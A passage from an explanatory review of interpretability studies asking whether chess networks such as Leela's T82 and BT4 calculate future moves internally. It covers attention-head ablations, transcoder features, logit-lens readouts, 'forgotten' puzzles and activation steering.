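In the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, the result reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than zeroing the one. Patching the whole head also has much less effect in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may have a different function there. They also used these puzzles to test whether the head actually moves information to the 2nd move's target, which is the same square as the 1st move's target in the other 83%. Cutting the connection from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd move's target had an even smaller effect, so the 1st move's target seems to be what matters.

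The weight shows where the information comes from and where it goes, but not what it is. L12H12 might bring g6 the result of playing the line through to mate, or just as well the result of a learned check that h4 is a safe square for a rook. The recogniser, the imagined network that solves the puzzle by checking features of the current board, would need such a connection too, because the result of its check on h4 has to reach g6 before it can affect the knight move's score.

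### Hiding the consequences of the 3rd move

Many of T82's heads have attention weights that match the way a piece moves. In a "knight head", for example, each square exchanges information mostly with the squares a knight's move away. Jenner and colleagues examined the weights in random positions and found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers. These *piece-movement heads* make up more than a fifth of the network's heads.

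Jenner and colleagues left out kings, pawns and queens for practical reasons. Few of their puzzles begin with a king move. Pawns advance and capture in different ways, and separate heads seem to handle the two. T82 has at most a handful of queen heads, perhaps because it combines rook and bishop heads to determine where a queen can go.

The team suspected that T82 uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after its *next* move as well as what it can do now. For example, a rook head could carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook on h4 would attack, even while the rook is still on d4. To test this, they cut the flow of information out of the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. If that move took a rook from d4 to h4, they would zero the weights in the 29 rook heads that carry information from h4 to every square except d4,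 including h4 itself. They left the weights from h4 to d4 in place so that the network could still take account of the move itself.

The g6 puzzle only illustrates the procedure. Its line ends in mate on the 3rd move, but the team ran the experiment on puzzles with longer lines, where the 3rd move has further consequences to work out.

In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of T82's top move fell by at least 1.5. This figure is not comparable with the 10% for L12H12, because this ablation removes far more weights. In the rook example, it zeroes 63 weights in each of 29 heads, or about 1,800 in total. In one control experiment, cutting the flow out of a random square had little effect, so removing this many weights is not enough to cause the drop. But patching had already shown that the 3rd move's target square holds unusually important information, so cutting it off might do more harm than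 cutting off a random square, whichever heads were involved. A second control therefore cut the flow out of the same square in heads for the *wrong* pieces, and this also had little effect. These results show that T82 depends on information that leaves the future square along the lines on which the future piece would move.

Of the results on T82, this ablation comes closest to showing that the network computes a consequence. A lookup table, meaning a hypothetical network that stores whole solutions, could mark h4 without using any information about what a rook would do there, so the ablation would not harm it. In T82, the information has to move from h4 to other squares before it can support the knight move.

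Even so, the recogniser would also fail under this ablation if one of its checks was whether a rook on h4 would attack the king. This fits the view of the commenter p.b., who described pattern recognition built on general circuits for where pieces can go. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a critical reply to the study, also interprets the study's evidence differently.

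The ablation also spared only the connection to the moving piece's starting square. When the 1st move's target lies on the same row or column as the 3rd move's target, the rook heads could carry information straight back to the 1st move's target, as L12H12 does. The ablation would then cut this direct route as well as information about the 3rd move's consequences. This could not happen within one head in the g6 puzzle, since a rook on h4 does not attack g6. But a rook on an empty board attacks 14 of the 63 other squares, so it could happen fairly often in other puzzles.

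A sharper test would use pieces that leave the board or move out of the way during the line. In the g6 puzzle, the pawn on h7 stands between h4 and the king until Black captures on g6. Researchers could measure the rook heads' weights between h4 and h8 in this puzzle, then compare them with the weights in a similar position where Black captures with a different pawn and the h7 pawn stays. If T82 computes the line, information should pass more freely between the two squares in the g6 puzzle, even though both positions start with a pawn on h7. Jenner and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

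### The same head at the 5th and 7th moves

If L12H12 carries out a step in a general procedure, it should also work for later moves. Cruz tested this by repeating the ablations on longer lines, sorting the puzzles by the same patterns of target squares as before: AAC (a sacrifice, then a move elsewhere), ABC (three different squares) and ACC (a recapture).

L12H12 carries information back from square C most strongly in the pattern AAC, less strongly in ABC, and not at all in ACC. The three moves in a pattern can be moves 1–3, 3–5 or 5–7. In five-move puzzles of type 11223, for example, AAC occurs twice, and the head mostly carries information from the later occurrence. It links the 5th move's target directly to the 1st move's target, and also to the 3rd move's. In a few types of seven-move puzzle, it contributes slightly by linking the 7th move's target to the 1st's.

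Other heads make similar transfers in other kinds of puzzle.

| Head | Transfer | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| L12H12 | From the 3rd, 5th or 7th target to the 1st, and from the 5th to the 3rd | After a sacrifice, especially in lines that end in checkmate |
| L12H17 | From the 3rd target to the 1st | In five-move lines, especially ones without checkmate |
| L13H3 | From the 3rd target to the 1st, more weakly | In some five-move lines that open with a sacrifice |
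| L11H10 and L11H13 | Unclear | In lines whose first three moves all land on one square |

L12H17 matters little in three-move puzzles, but in five-move puzzles where the 5th move returns to the square of the 1st, T82 depends on it more than on L12H12. One of Cruz's more surprising results is that different parts of the network handle mating and non-mating lines. A player who calculates moves one by one would follow both kinds of line in the same way and find out only at the end whether there was a mate.

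Cruz included every puzzle type with at least 50 examples, so the patterns are less likely to result from selecting favourable types. The patterns still have exceptions. Type 12334 contains AAC at moves 3 to 5, so L12H12 should mainly carry information from the target of the 5th move, but it mainly carries information from the target of the 3rd. In types 12344, 1112345 and 1234567, Cruz could not tell which squares the head was connecting. Cruz's proposed pattern for L12H17 also does not cover 11222 and 12223, two of the types that responded strongly when Cruz patched that head.

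### A general procedure or a general pattern

The reuse of L12H12 counts against the simplest version of the pattern account, in which T82 has learned a separate list of conditions for each combination. If the lists were separate, we would have no reason to expect a mate on the 3rd move and a mate on the 5th to depend on the same head. The reuse also supports Jenner's reply to p.b. that the attention heads are evidence of mechanisms shared across many kinds of position.

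But another explanation is possible, because a head sets its weights largely by comparing the information stored at two squares. Suppose earlier layers mark g6 as a square where a piece gets captured and h4 as a square where a strong follow-up lands. A head that has learned to connect the first kind of square with the second will do so wherever the two marks appear, whether the follow-up is the 3rd move or the 5th. L12H12 could then work at several depths after learning only one relation between squares. Cruz describes the model as having learned "general pattern-matching mechanisms".

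The dependence on captures fits this explanation better than a procedure for following lines. Such a procedure would have to bring the result back from the end of a line whether the last move was a recapture or the follow-up to a sacrifice, but L12H12 does nothing for recaptures. Another head might handle those, but types 122 and 123 do not depend strongly on any single head.

L12H12 links the 5th move's square directly to the 1st's. To bring a result back one step at a time, a network would move it from the 5th move's square to the 3rd's in one layer and from the 3rd's to the 1st's in a later layer. L12H12 cannot do both, because it makes all its transfers at once, in layer 12.

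Information could still travel back in two steps. In puzzles such as type 11223, L12H12 moves information from the 5th move's target to the 3rd's, and L13H3, one layer later, moves information from the 3rd's to the 1st's. Researchers could test whether the two heads form a relay by cutting the first connection and checking whether the information L13H3 passes on changes. A change would be evidence that the second step depends on the first. Cruz's ablations don't provide this evidence because each one measures only a connection's effect on the final choice.

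### Splitting BT4 into readable features

An attention head can do several jobs at once, and so can the *feed-forward* part of each layer, which processes each square separately. Lin and colleagues therefore divided BT4, the newer Leela network, into much smaller units. BT4 has 15 layers, as T82 does, but it uses 1,024 numbers per square and 32 heads per layer.

For each feed-forward part, they trained a substitute called a *transcoder*. It takes the same input x as the original and has to produce nearly the same output, but it must do so by way of a long list z in which almost every entry is zero:

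z = TopK(W_E x + b_E), and output ≈ W_D z + b_D.

The list has 16,384 entries, called *features*. The TopK operation keeps the 30 largest on each square and sets the rest to zero. Each active feature then multiplies its own column of W_D, a fixed set of 1,024 numbers, by its activation and adds the result to the output. Because so few features are active at a time, each one tends to stand for something a person can recognise.

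For attention, they used *low-rank sparse attention* (Lorsa), which replaces each layer's 32 heads with 16,384 tiny ones, again with 30 active on each square. Each tiny head has its own attention weights but moves only one number between squares. Its activation on square i is the sum of A(i, j) × v(j) over all squares j, where A(i, j) is the attention weight and v(j) is the number that square j supplies. The separate terms show which squares the information came from.

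Three chess players rated the consistency of each unit's activations from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for BT4's own feed-forward neurons. Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for some features and checked them against the games. One feature was active on enemy knights and nowhere else. Features for tactics were less exact. Of the squares where a feature for mate threats by the enemy queen was active, 67.0% fitted its rule, but the feature was active on only 10.0% of all the squares that fitted the rule. Lin and colleagues suggest that other, more specific features may cover some of the remaining squares.

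To explain a candidate move, they then build a *reasoning pathway*.

1. They run BT4 on the position and record the active features.
2. They remove one feature's contribution, let BT4 finish the forward pass, and measure the change in the move's probability. They repeat this for every active feature.
3. They keep the features with the largest effects, 200 of them in their main example.
4. They remove each of these in turn and measure the change in the later ones. A change of more than 10% of a later feature's activation counts as a link.

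The interventions take place in BT4 itself, so their effects are those of the real network, but the pathways can only include what the substitutes capture. The average size of the substitutes' error was up to 30% of the average size of the original output, and Lorsa was least accurate in the middle layers. In T82, patching the 3rd move's target matters most in those layers. If BT4 is similar, the substitutes could miss some of the computation that researchers most want to see.

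### A mate in one that BT4 underrates

The main example is the position from the previous section in which White's queen on h3 can give mate by taking the pawn on h7, where the bishop on d3 protects it. BT4 gives this move only 28.8%, against 35.8% for taking a knight on g7 with the f6 pawn and 26.1% for moving the queen to d7. This failure is unusual, since BT4 chose the right move in 99.6% of 20,000 sampled mate-in-one puzzles.

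| Intervention | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the connection from the bishop's square to h7 in three Lorsa features | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the contribution of the same three features | 0.7% |
| Make h7 look defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Take White's pawn off g2 on the real board | 91.7% |
| Remove the feature that marks White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The three Lorsa features are in layers 1, 7 and 8, and all of them carry information to h7 that the bishop controls that square. Cutting these connections lowers the mating move's probability by only about five percentage points. Lin and colleagues attribute this small effect to several layers holding similar information, so losing some features matters little. They therefore subtracted twice the features' contribution, which lowered the move's probability to 0.7%. This result probably overstates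 how much BT4 depends on these three features, because subtracting twice the contribution removes the information and also pushes the activations equally far in the opposite direction.

Removing the g2 pawn's feature raises the mating move's probability by about 62 percentage points, even though the pawn plays no part in the mate. Lin and colleagues explain this by a chain of effects. The pawn protects the queen on h3, and removing its feature weakens a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%. They infer that BT4 then treats the queen as unprotected and is more likely to move it. A feature for threats from enemy rooks and queens also shifts from g2 to g7, which makes BT4 less likely to capture on g7 with the f6 pawn.

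Tests of the intermediate steps only weakly support the proposed chain. Directly weakening the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of the mating move by 3.62 points, a small part of the 62-point increase. It also raised the probability of the queen's move to d7 by 2.03 points, whereas removing the pawn's feature cut it from 26.1% to 0.28%. Copying the threat feature from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.8% to 32.6%, while removing the pawn's feature lowered it to 1.2%. So the method found a feature that strongly affects the decision, but the features proposed as links account for little of that effect.

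The example shows that the pathways can pick out information BT4 uses about which pieces control which squares. The mate is only one move away, so finding it does not require BT4 to represent a later turn.

### The pathway for a knight sacrifice

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues give an example with the same solution as the g6 puzzle, a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by mate with a rook on h4. BT4 chooses the sacrifice. In its pathway, one feature marks g6 as a square that Black's h7 pawn defends, while a cluster of rook-attack features is active on h4. Lorsa features, including one in the last layer, then carry this information from h4 to g6, where it raises the knight move's score.

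The route from h4 to g6 matches the one that L12H12 provides in T82. BT4 and T82 were trained separately, so the match suggests that routing information through the future square is not just an accident of one training run. The example also indicates some of what the information is about, because the features on h4 concern rook attacks, while the L12H12 result shows only that something passes between the squares.

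The pathway includes a trace of Black's reply, since the h7 pawn can capture on g6 because it defends that square. But the pawn already defends g6 on the current board. Lin and colleagues do not describe a feature that marks h7 as empty after the capture, which is the change that opens the column. They also do not report that removing the feature for the pawn's defence of g6 changes the rook features on h4. A simulator would need that dependence, because the rook's mate works only if the pawn captures. Lin and colleagues give probabilities before and after an intervention for the mate in one, but not for this example.

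Two other examples are similar. In the first, Black's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and BT4 moves a knight to defend the square. A feature in the second-to-last layer places on h7 the information that the knight can defend it, and a feature in the last layer carries that information to the square the knight moves to. In the second, BT4 gives 42.7% to a difficult knight sacrifice on e5, and the pathway includes features for a later queen move to f7 and a plausible reply by Black's queen. Lin and colleagues chose these positions individually, so the examples show what a pathway can contain, but not how often BT4's choices depend on later moves.

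### Separate pathways for candidate moves

Lin and colleagues also measured how much the pathways for BT4's two most likely moves overlap. To calculate this *path overlap*, they took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. If the sets shared 10 features, the overlap would be 10/190, or about 5%.

| Positions | Mean path overlap |
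|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| Confident (top two moves at least 80 points apart) | 1.63% |
| Confused (top two moves within 20 points) | 8.39% |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Randomly sampled features, for comparison | 0.17% |

An overlap of 7.05% corresponds to about 13 shared features out of 100, and 1.63% to about three. *Path cohesion* is the average relative change in a later feature when researchers remove an earlier one from the same pathway, and *path coupling* is the same average for two features from different pathways. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling 1.8%, so removing a feature strongly affects its own move's pathway but barely affects the other move's pathway. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

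Part of this separation follows from the network's design. The policy output scores each move from its source and target squares alone, so information about different moves has to end up in different places. In 1,000 random positions, the share of features' influence located on the chosen move's two squares rose through the layers to nearly 100% in the last one. Two moves that share no square would therefore have largely separate pathways near the output even if BT4 scored both by simple rules about the current board.

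Each pathway belongs to a move, and a network could have one for every move without comparing lines. The pathway for the knight sacrifice includes the rook's later mate, but the pathway for a quiet pawn move might contain only features of the current position. The overlap, cohesion and coupling figures would not distinguish these cases, because none of them measures whether a feature concerns a later turn.

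Low coupling can also occur whether or not a network searches internally. A network could search by following each line separately and reducing it to a score, with the scores compared only in the final step that converts them into probabilities. Its pathways would never interact. A network that scored each first move by pattern recognition and compared the scores in the same way would have equally separate pathways. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to identify the later moves in both pathways and show that changing a later move in one line changes that line's score. Cruz's patching of two-line puzzles begins to do this for T82.

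Cruz also examined L12H12 in those two-line puzzles. The head linked each line's 3rd move to the same line's 1st move, with no significant links between the lines. But in a few positions that Cruz built by hand, in which either of two sacrifices leads to mate, L12H12 also linked the mating square of one line to the first move of the other. Cruz suggests that this could reflect a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. It could also mean that the head connects any promising sacrifice with any square where mate is possible, whether or not that sacrifice leads to that mate.

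## Reading out the network's choice layer by layer

The *logit lens* shows which move a network would play if it stopped partway through its layers. Researchers take the activations from an intermediate layer and send them straight to the final move-choosing step, skipping the layers in between. A logit is the raw score a network gives each option before converting the scores into probabilities. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method for language models in 2020.

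Skipping layers is easy in most language models because each layer only adds to the residual stream. T82 also rescales the stream twice in every layer, so the activations after layer 6, for example, are not in the form the policy output normally receives. Sandmann and colleagues solve this by keeping the later layers' rescaling steps and setting to zero what their attention and feed-forward parts would add. They then send the activations for all 64 squares through the unchanged policy output.

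One of their examples resembles the g6 puzzle with the colours reversed. Black sacrifices a knight on g3, White's h-pawn captures it, and Black's rook gives mate on h6. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 14 is the last.

| Readout after | Most likely move | Its probability | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Queen to f2 | 24.0% | 6.5% |
| Layer 0 | Queen captures on e5 | 23.4% | 0.1% |
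| Layer 6 | Knight sacrifice | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Layer 9 | Queen check on g1 | 49.0% | 19.0% |
| Layer 11 | Knight sacrifice | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Layer 12 | Rook to h6 | 51.7% | 28.0% |
| Layer 13 | Knight sacrifice | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Layer 14 (final) | Knight sacrifice | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The rook move ranked first after layer 12 is the line's mating move, played two moves too early. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that it ranks high because it creates threats along the h-file. It could also rank high because layer 12 holds information about the rook's later move. The rook can already go to h6, so the lens would show that information as support for playing the move now.

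### Playing strength at each depth

In the autumn 2026 revision of their paper, Sandmann and colleagues report a tournament between the readouts. Each pair played from 200 standard openings, once with each colour, and each readout always chose its most likely move. The readouts also played against other bots on Lichess. The results are in Elo, the usual scale of chess strength, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%.

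| Readout after | Tournament Elo | Lichess rating, rapid games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 2237 |

In the tournament, strength rises by 642 points up to layer 5, by only 124 over the next six layers, and by 1,151 over the last three, including 598 from the last layer alone. Until about layer 12, a readout's ranking of the legal moves has little to do with the final ranking, although its probabilities are about as concentrated as the final ones. The late layers therefore reorder the moves more than they raise the probability of a move that already ranked first.

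The middle layers may still contribute to the choice during the plateau. In the g6 puzzle, the lens scores the knight move using only the squares f4 and g6, so it misses anything stored on h4. Patching showed that the 3rd move's target square matters most in the middle layers. L12H12 then carries information from that square to the 1st move's target in layer 12, where the steep rise begins. This timing suggests that T82 does much of its work on later moves before layer 12 and then uses the results to rank the present moves. A step-by-step calculation could use twelve rounds of attention in layers 0 to 11, but only three if it began after the plateau.

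The timing is also consistent with a recogniser. Because the tournament measures ordinary play, much of the late rise may come from knowledge unrelated to later moves.

Results from another chess network also give reason not to equate deeper layers with longer lines. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examines Maia-3, an eight-layer network trained to imitate human players. Maia-3 takes a skill rating as an input, so Litman could vary its skill without changing its parameters. He removed each attention head in turn, measured the change in a move's score, and calculated the heads' average layer, weighting each head by the size of its effect. If heads in layer 2 produced 60% of the total effect and heads in layer 6 produced 40%, this average would be 3.6.

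Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the average 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks of the king and queen, and it also moved the average deeper for quiet moves and blunders. To see whether the kind of tactic mattered, Litman subtracted the shift for the best other move in the same position. The remaining shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices it was indistinguishable from zero. The network therefore relied on deeper heads at higher ratings, but this effect did not grow with the length of the line. The study did not test for look-ahead, and T82 may differ.

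### Solutions that appear and then disappear

In some puzzles, the lens also ranks the correct move first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They found 8,648 among about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, using filters similar to Jenner and colleagues' for difficulty and a clear reply. They also required T82 to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, which excludes puzzles that T82 could not reliably continue.

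In one of them, Black wins by giving up a rook to capture on g4. The capture ranks first from layer 4 to layer 13, with 88.0% after layer 10 and 61.0% after layer 13. The last layer cuts it to 12.1% and puts a quieter rook check first, with 40.4%.

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the 8,648 puzzles, and in 68.3% T82 plays a quiet move instead. The difficulty filters probably account for some of the sacrifices. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles without those filters, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. Forgotten puzzles also occur in several other Leela networks, none wider than T82.

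To test whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles or something else overrides it, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the main tests from the original study. The patching results were similar to those on solved puzzles. Setting L12H12's weight from the 1st move's target to the 3rd move's target to zero lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles. In 61.6%, zeroing this one weight had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 together.

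Probes found the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles, against 90% on solved ones. Some of this gap may be unrelated to look-ahead, because probes on a network with random parameters also did worse on the forgotten puzzles. The forgotten set is little more than a third the size of the solved set, so the probes had fewer examples to learn from.

### Right moves for shallow reasons

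An intermediate layer can rank the correct move first even if the network has not calculated the line. Early readouts favour captures, and 77.9% of the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles are captures. In one puzzle, Black's mate begins with a queen sacrifice that captures on b1. That move already has a probability of 62.9% after layer 0, when information has passed between squares only once. A general bias towards captures explains this much better than calculation of the line does. Each puzzle also has more than a dozen intermediate readouts, which gives the correct move many chances to rank first by luck.

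Sandmann and colleagues reply that T82 often drops the solution very late. The correct move ranks first in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles after layer 13, and in 63.4% after the attention part of layer 14. The feed-forward part of layer 14 then moves it out of first place in all of these puzzles. This shows where the network overrides the solution, but a move that ranked high for shallow reasons could also stay there until that layer.

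Their second reply is stronger. If the readout only favoured checks and captures, cutting the connection from the 3rd move's target should barely change it. They took 2,068 puzzles in which patching the 3rd move's target had a clear effect and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. They then cut connections in L12H12 and in L13H3, which makes a similar transfer one layer later, and checked whether the move still ranked first.

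| Attention weights set to zero | Correct move loses first place after layer 13 |
|---|---|
| 3rd move's target to 1st move's target, in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Largest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| 3rd move's target to 1st move's target, in both heads | 44.4% |
| Largest other weight in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

In a sizeable share of these puzzles, the correct move ranked first because of information from the future square. Sandmann and colleagues treat the percentages as lower bounds, since the information can also take other routes. But the correct move stayed first in more than half of the 2,068 puzzles, and the test did not cover puzzles in which it ranked first only at an earlier layer. Some of the 8,648 hits were probably due to chance. The test also does not show how T82 obtained the information.

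### The low forecast

In these puzzles, the value output gives the player an average win probability of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% on solved puzzles. This seems at first to count against the claim that look-ahead works here, since we might expect a higher forecast if T82 had found a winning line. The forecast rises to 75.6% after a program plays the correct move and runs the network again, but by then the network's input is the next position.

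Sandmann and colleagues argue that the forecast is low because T82 will probably play a move other than the winning one. The value output learned to predict the results of games, so it should reflect the moves T82 is likely to play. They averaged the win probabilities after each legal move, weighting each by the policy's probability for that move, and got 23.0%, close to the direct forecast. This explanation removes the apparent contradiction, but the policy and the forecast could agree in the same way in a network that had never found the winning line.

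### Checking the training target

T82 learned to predict a search's visit counts, so it might play quiet moves in these puzzles because the search does. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings that had produced T82's training data. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and it visited that move most in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have favoured the correct move.

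The readout after layer 13 was closer to this target than the final policy was in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones. This is what we would expect if the last layer applies a preference that usually improves the policy but is wrong in the forgotten puzzles. The full engine can correct the mistake by searching. It plays the correct move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with a budget of eight positions, and in 99.1% with 2,048.

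### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues think this is a preference for safe play. To measure it, they used Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine whose hand-written evaluation has separate terms for features such as king safety and threats. They calculated how much each legal move changes a term, then averaged the changes, weighted by a layer's move probabilities. Suppose a readout gives 70% to a move that lowers king safety by 20 points and 30% to a move that raises it by 10. The average is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10 = −11, so this readout favors moves that make the player's own king less safe.

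Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the late layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and away from attacking. To test whether this shift causes T82 to drop solutions, the team changed the activations directly, a technique called *steering*. For each term and layer, they found the direction in the activations that most increases the final policy's preference for that term. They then changed the activations h on every square to

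h′ = h + α × m × v,

where v is that direction with length 1, m is the average size of the layer's activations, and α sets the strength. A negative α weakens the preference.

The best setting was α = −0.5 at layer 13, in the direction for reducing the opponent's threats. With this setting, the network solved 519 of the 10,000 general puzzles that T82 had failed, and failed 129 that T82 had solved. The solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, and the result was about the same when the team chose the setting on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other. On the forgotten set, which the team had not used to choose the setting, the network recovered 71.7% of the puzzles.

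Steering might work simply by making T82 more willing to sacrifice, check and capture, since the right first move is one of these in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than restore dropped solutions. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether willingness to play such moves explains the effect by measuring how well each of 31 Stockfish terms distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other moves. Terms that did this better also tended to work better for steering, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.45 on two measures of success. But three of the four safety-related terms worked clearly better than this trend predicts, and the fourth, the player's own king safety, worked only slightly better.

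Steering at layer 2 worked almost as well, with a solve rate of 92.1%, and gives more direct evidence of an override. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered, the middle readouts stayed close to their usual values, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the last layer. If steering had worked by helping T82 find the solutions, the correct moves should have gained probability in the middle readouts. Together, these results make a late preference for safety the best available explanation for many of the dropped solutions, although Sandmann and colleagues do not identify the components that produce it.

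Puzzles also mostly test positions where caution is a mistake, because their winning moves are so often forcing. When Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 further on puzzle solutions alone, its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo. They attribute the loss to training on positions unlike those in the network's own games, so reduced caution may not be the cause. But the result does show that a network can get better at puzzles while getting worse at chess.

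### Wrong moves as evidence

In a forgotten puzzle, T82 already ends up choosing a move other than the correct one, so damaging the representation of a future move may not change its choice even if T82 uses that future move. In Sandmann and colleagues' main example, T82 gives the correct move only 5.8%, and cutting the single weight in L12H12 lowers this to 1.0%. The information was raising the move's score, but not by enough to make it T82's first choice. The disturbance criterion should therefore apply to the scores of moves as well as to the move played.

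This also affects how much we can learn from a failed puzzle. The network may never have represented the line, or it may have represented it but given more weight to another preference. Miłosz and colleagues found that the correct move ranked second in 71% of the positions where BT4 chose a wrong move on their puzzles. This could mean that the line almost decided the move, but a simple preference for checks could also explain the ranking, so researchers would still need to repeat the internal tests on the failed puzzles.

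## Testing play on unfamiliar and surprising positions

A network's moves cannot prove how it chose them, but a recogniser and a simulator should make different mistakes. A recogniser should do worse on arrangements of pieces that were rare in training, even when the line is short, while a simulator should do worse on long lines, even when every piece stands on a familiar square. Testing this doesn't require access to activations, so researchers have tried it on several chess networks besides T82.

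### Strength without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish 16, a conventional engine that searches. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games, and the transformers were trained to predict these 15.3 billion estimates.

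To choose a move, a program gives the network the current position and one legal move, records the forecast, and repeats this for every other legal move, about 30 on average. The network never receives the resulting position, so it has to compute the move's effects itself.

Ruoss and colleagues compared their networks with others, including T82. (They describe T82 as convolutional, an older type of network, but its name and dimensions match the transformer in the look-ahead studies.)

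| Player | Tournament Elo | Lichess rating, mostly against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| T82, policy only | 2292 | 2224 | 88.6% |
| T82, value after each legal move | 2418 | 2318 | 95.9% |
| T82 with a search of 400 simulations | 2858 | 2620 | 99.6% |
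| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |

Their largest network and T82's policy are seven Elo points apart, but T82's policy fails about two and a half times as many puzzles. Their smallest network solves as many puzzles as T82's policy but is 267 points weaker. A rating is therefore a poor measure of how well a network handles the forced lines in which look-ahead should matter most.

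More recent work supports the same conclusion. Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 further through self-play without search, with a penalty for dropping moves that the original policy rated highly. Accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%, while playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly. Without the penalty, the network became more likely to play short mates, but its probability of playing a full mate in five fell to 7% of its original value. Such changes are larger for longer lines because a line's probability is the product of the probabilities of its moves.

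### One network with two ratings

The 270-million-parameter network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, and 2299 against mostly bots. Its tournament rating is also 2299, but they set the tournament scale to match the Lichess rating against bots, so the tournament figure doesn't independently confirm it. They offer three explanations for the gap of almost 600 points between the ratings against humans and bots.

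Humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Humans also tend to resign lost positions and bots do not, which matters because the network is bad at finishing games. Its training data gave every forced mate the same score of 100%, so it cannot distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five and may switch between plans until the game is drawn. Ruoss and colleagues partly corrected this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all were clearly winning.

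The third explanation, tactical blunders, bears directly on look-ahead. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that in most losses to bots, a single blunder decided the game. In one game the network, playing Black, took a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White pushed a pawn from g3 to g4, which cut off the bishop's retreat and let White's queen on f3 attack it along the row. Black lost the bishop two moves later. To anticipate this, the network had to account for what would change when the pawn left g3. An engine that searches finds such replies easily, while a human in a fast game may miss them, so the rating against humans may overstate the network's look-ahead.

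Ruoss and colleagues do not establish how much each explanation contributes. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind because nobody has tested them at the slow time controls used in serious tournaments. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* objects that the masters who commented on the network's games did not play against it.

### Why strong play is not enough

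Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions also appeared in the training data, so the network did not score 95.4% by memorising positions. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that large transformers can approximate sophisticated algorithms and are more than "mere" pattern recognisers. But their result does not rule out that the network solved the puzzles by recognising patterns.

Nor does solving a whole puzzle require a plan, as Ruoss and colleagues note, because the program runs the network again after each reply.

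They also varied the number of layers while holding the number of parameters fixed, reasoning that a transformer might carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Extra layers would also help a network build complicated patterns from simple ones, so the gain from depth is consistent with both explanations. The results were also uneven, with the four-layer network doing worse than the two-layer one.

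The blog post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (2024) proposes that everything a neural network does comes from many simple learned functions, with later layers using the results of earlier ones. T82's piece-movement heads might be examples. Strong play could not refute this idea because, as the post concedes, almost any computation breaks down into simple functions if their number is unlimited. The idea is also compatible with look-ahead, because a simulator would consist of simple functions too. A network looks ahead if some of these functions work out a later position for others to use.

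### Composed chess problems

In September 2024, the commenter p.b., who had argued that T82 may be a recogniser, made the strongest behavioural case against internal search. According to p.b., the value output of Leela's network should forecast a win if the network finds the first move of a mating line by searching ahead to the mate, but the forecast could be moderate or low if the network has recognised a promising pattern.

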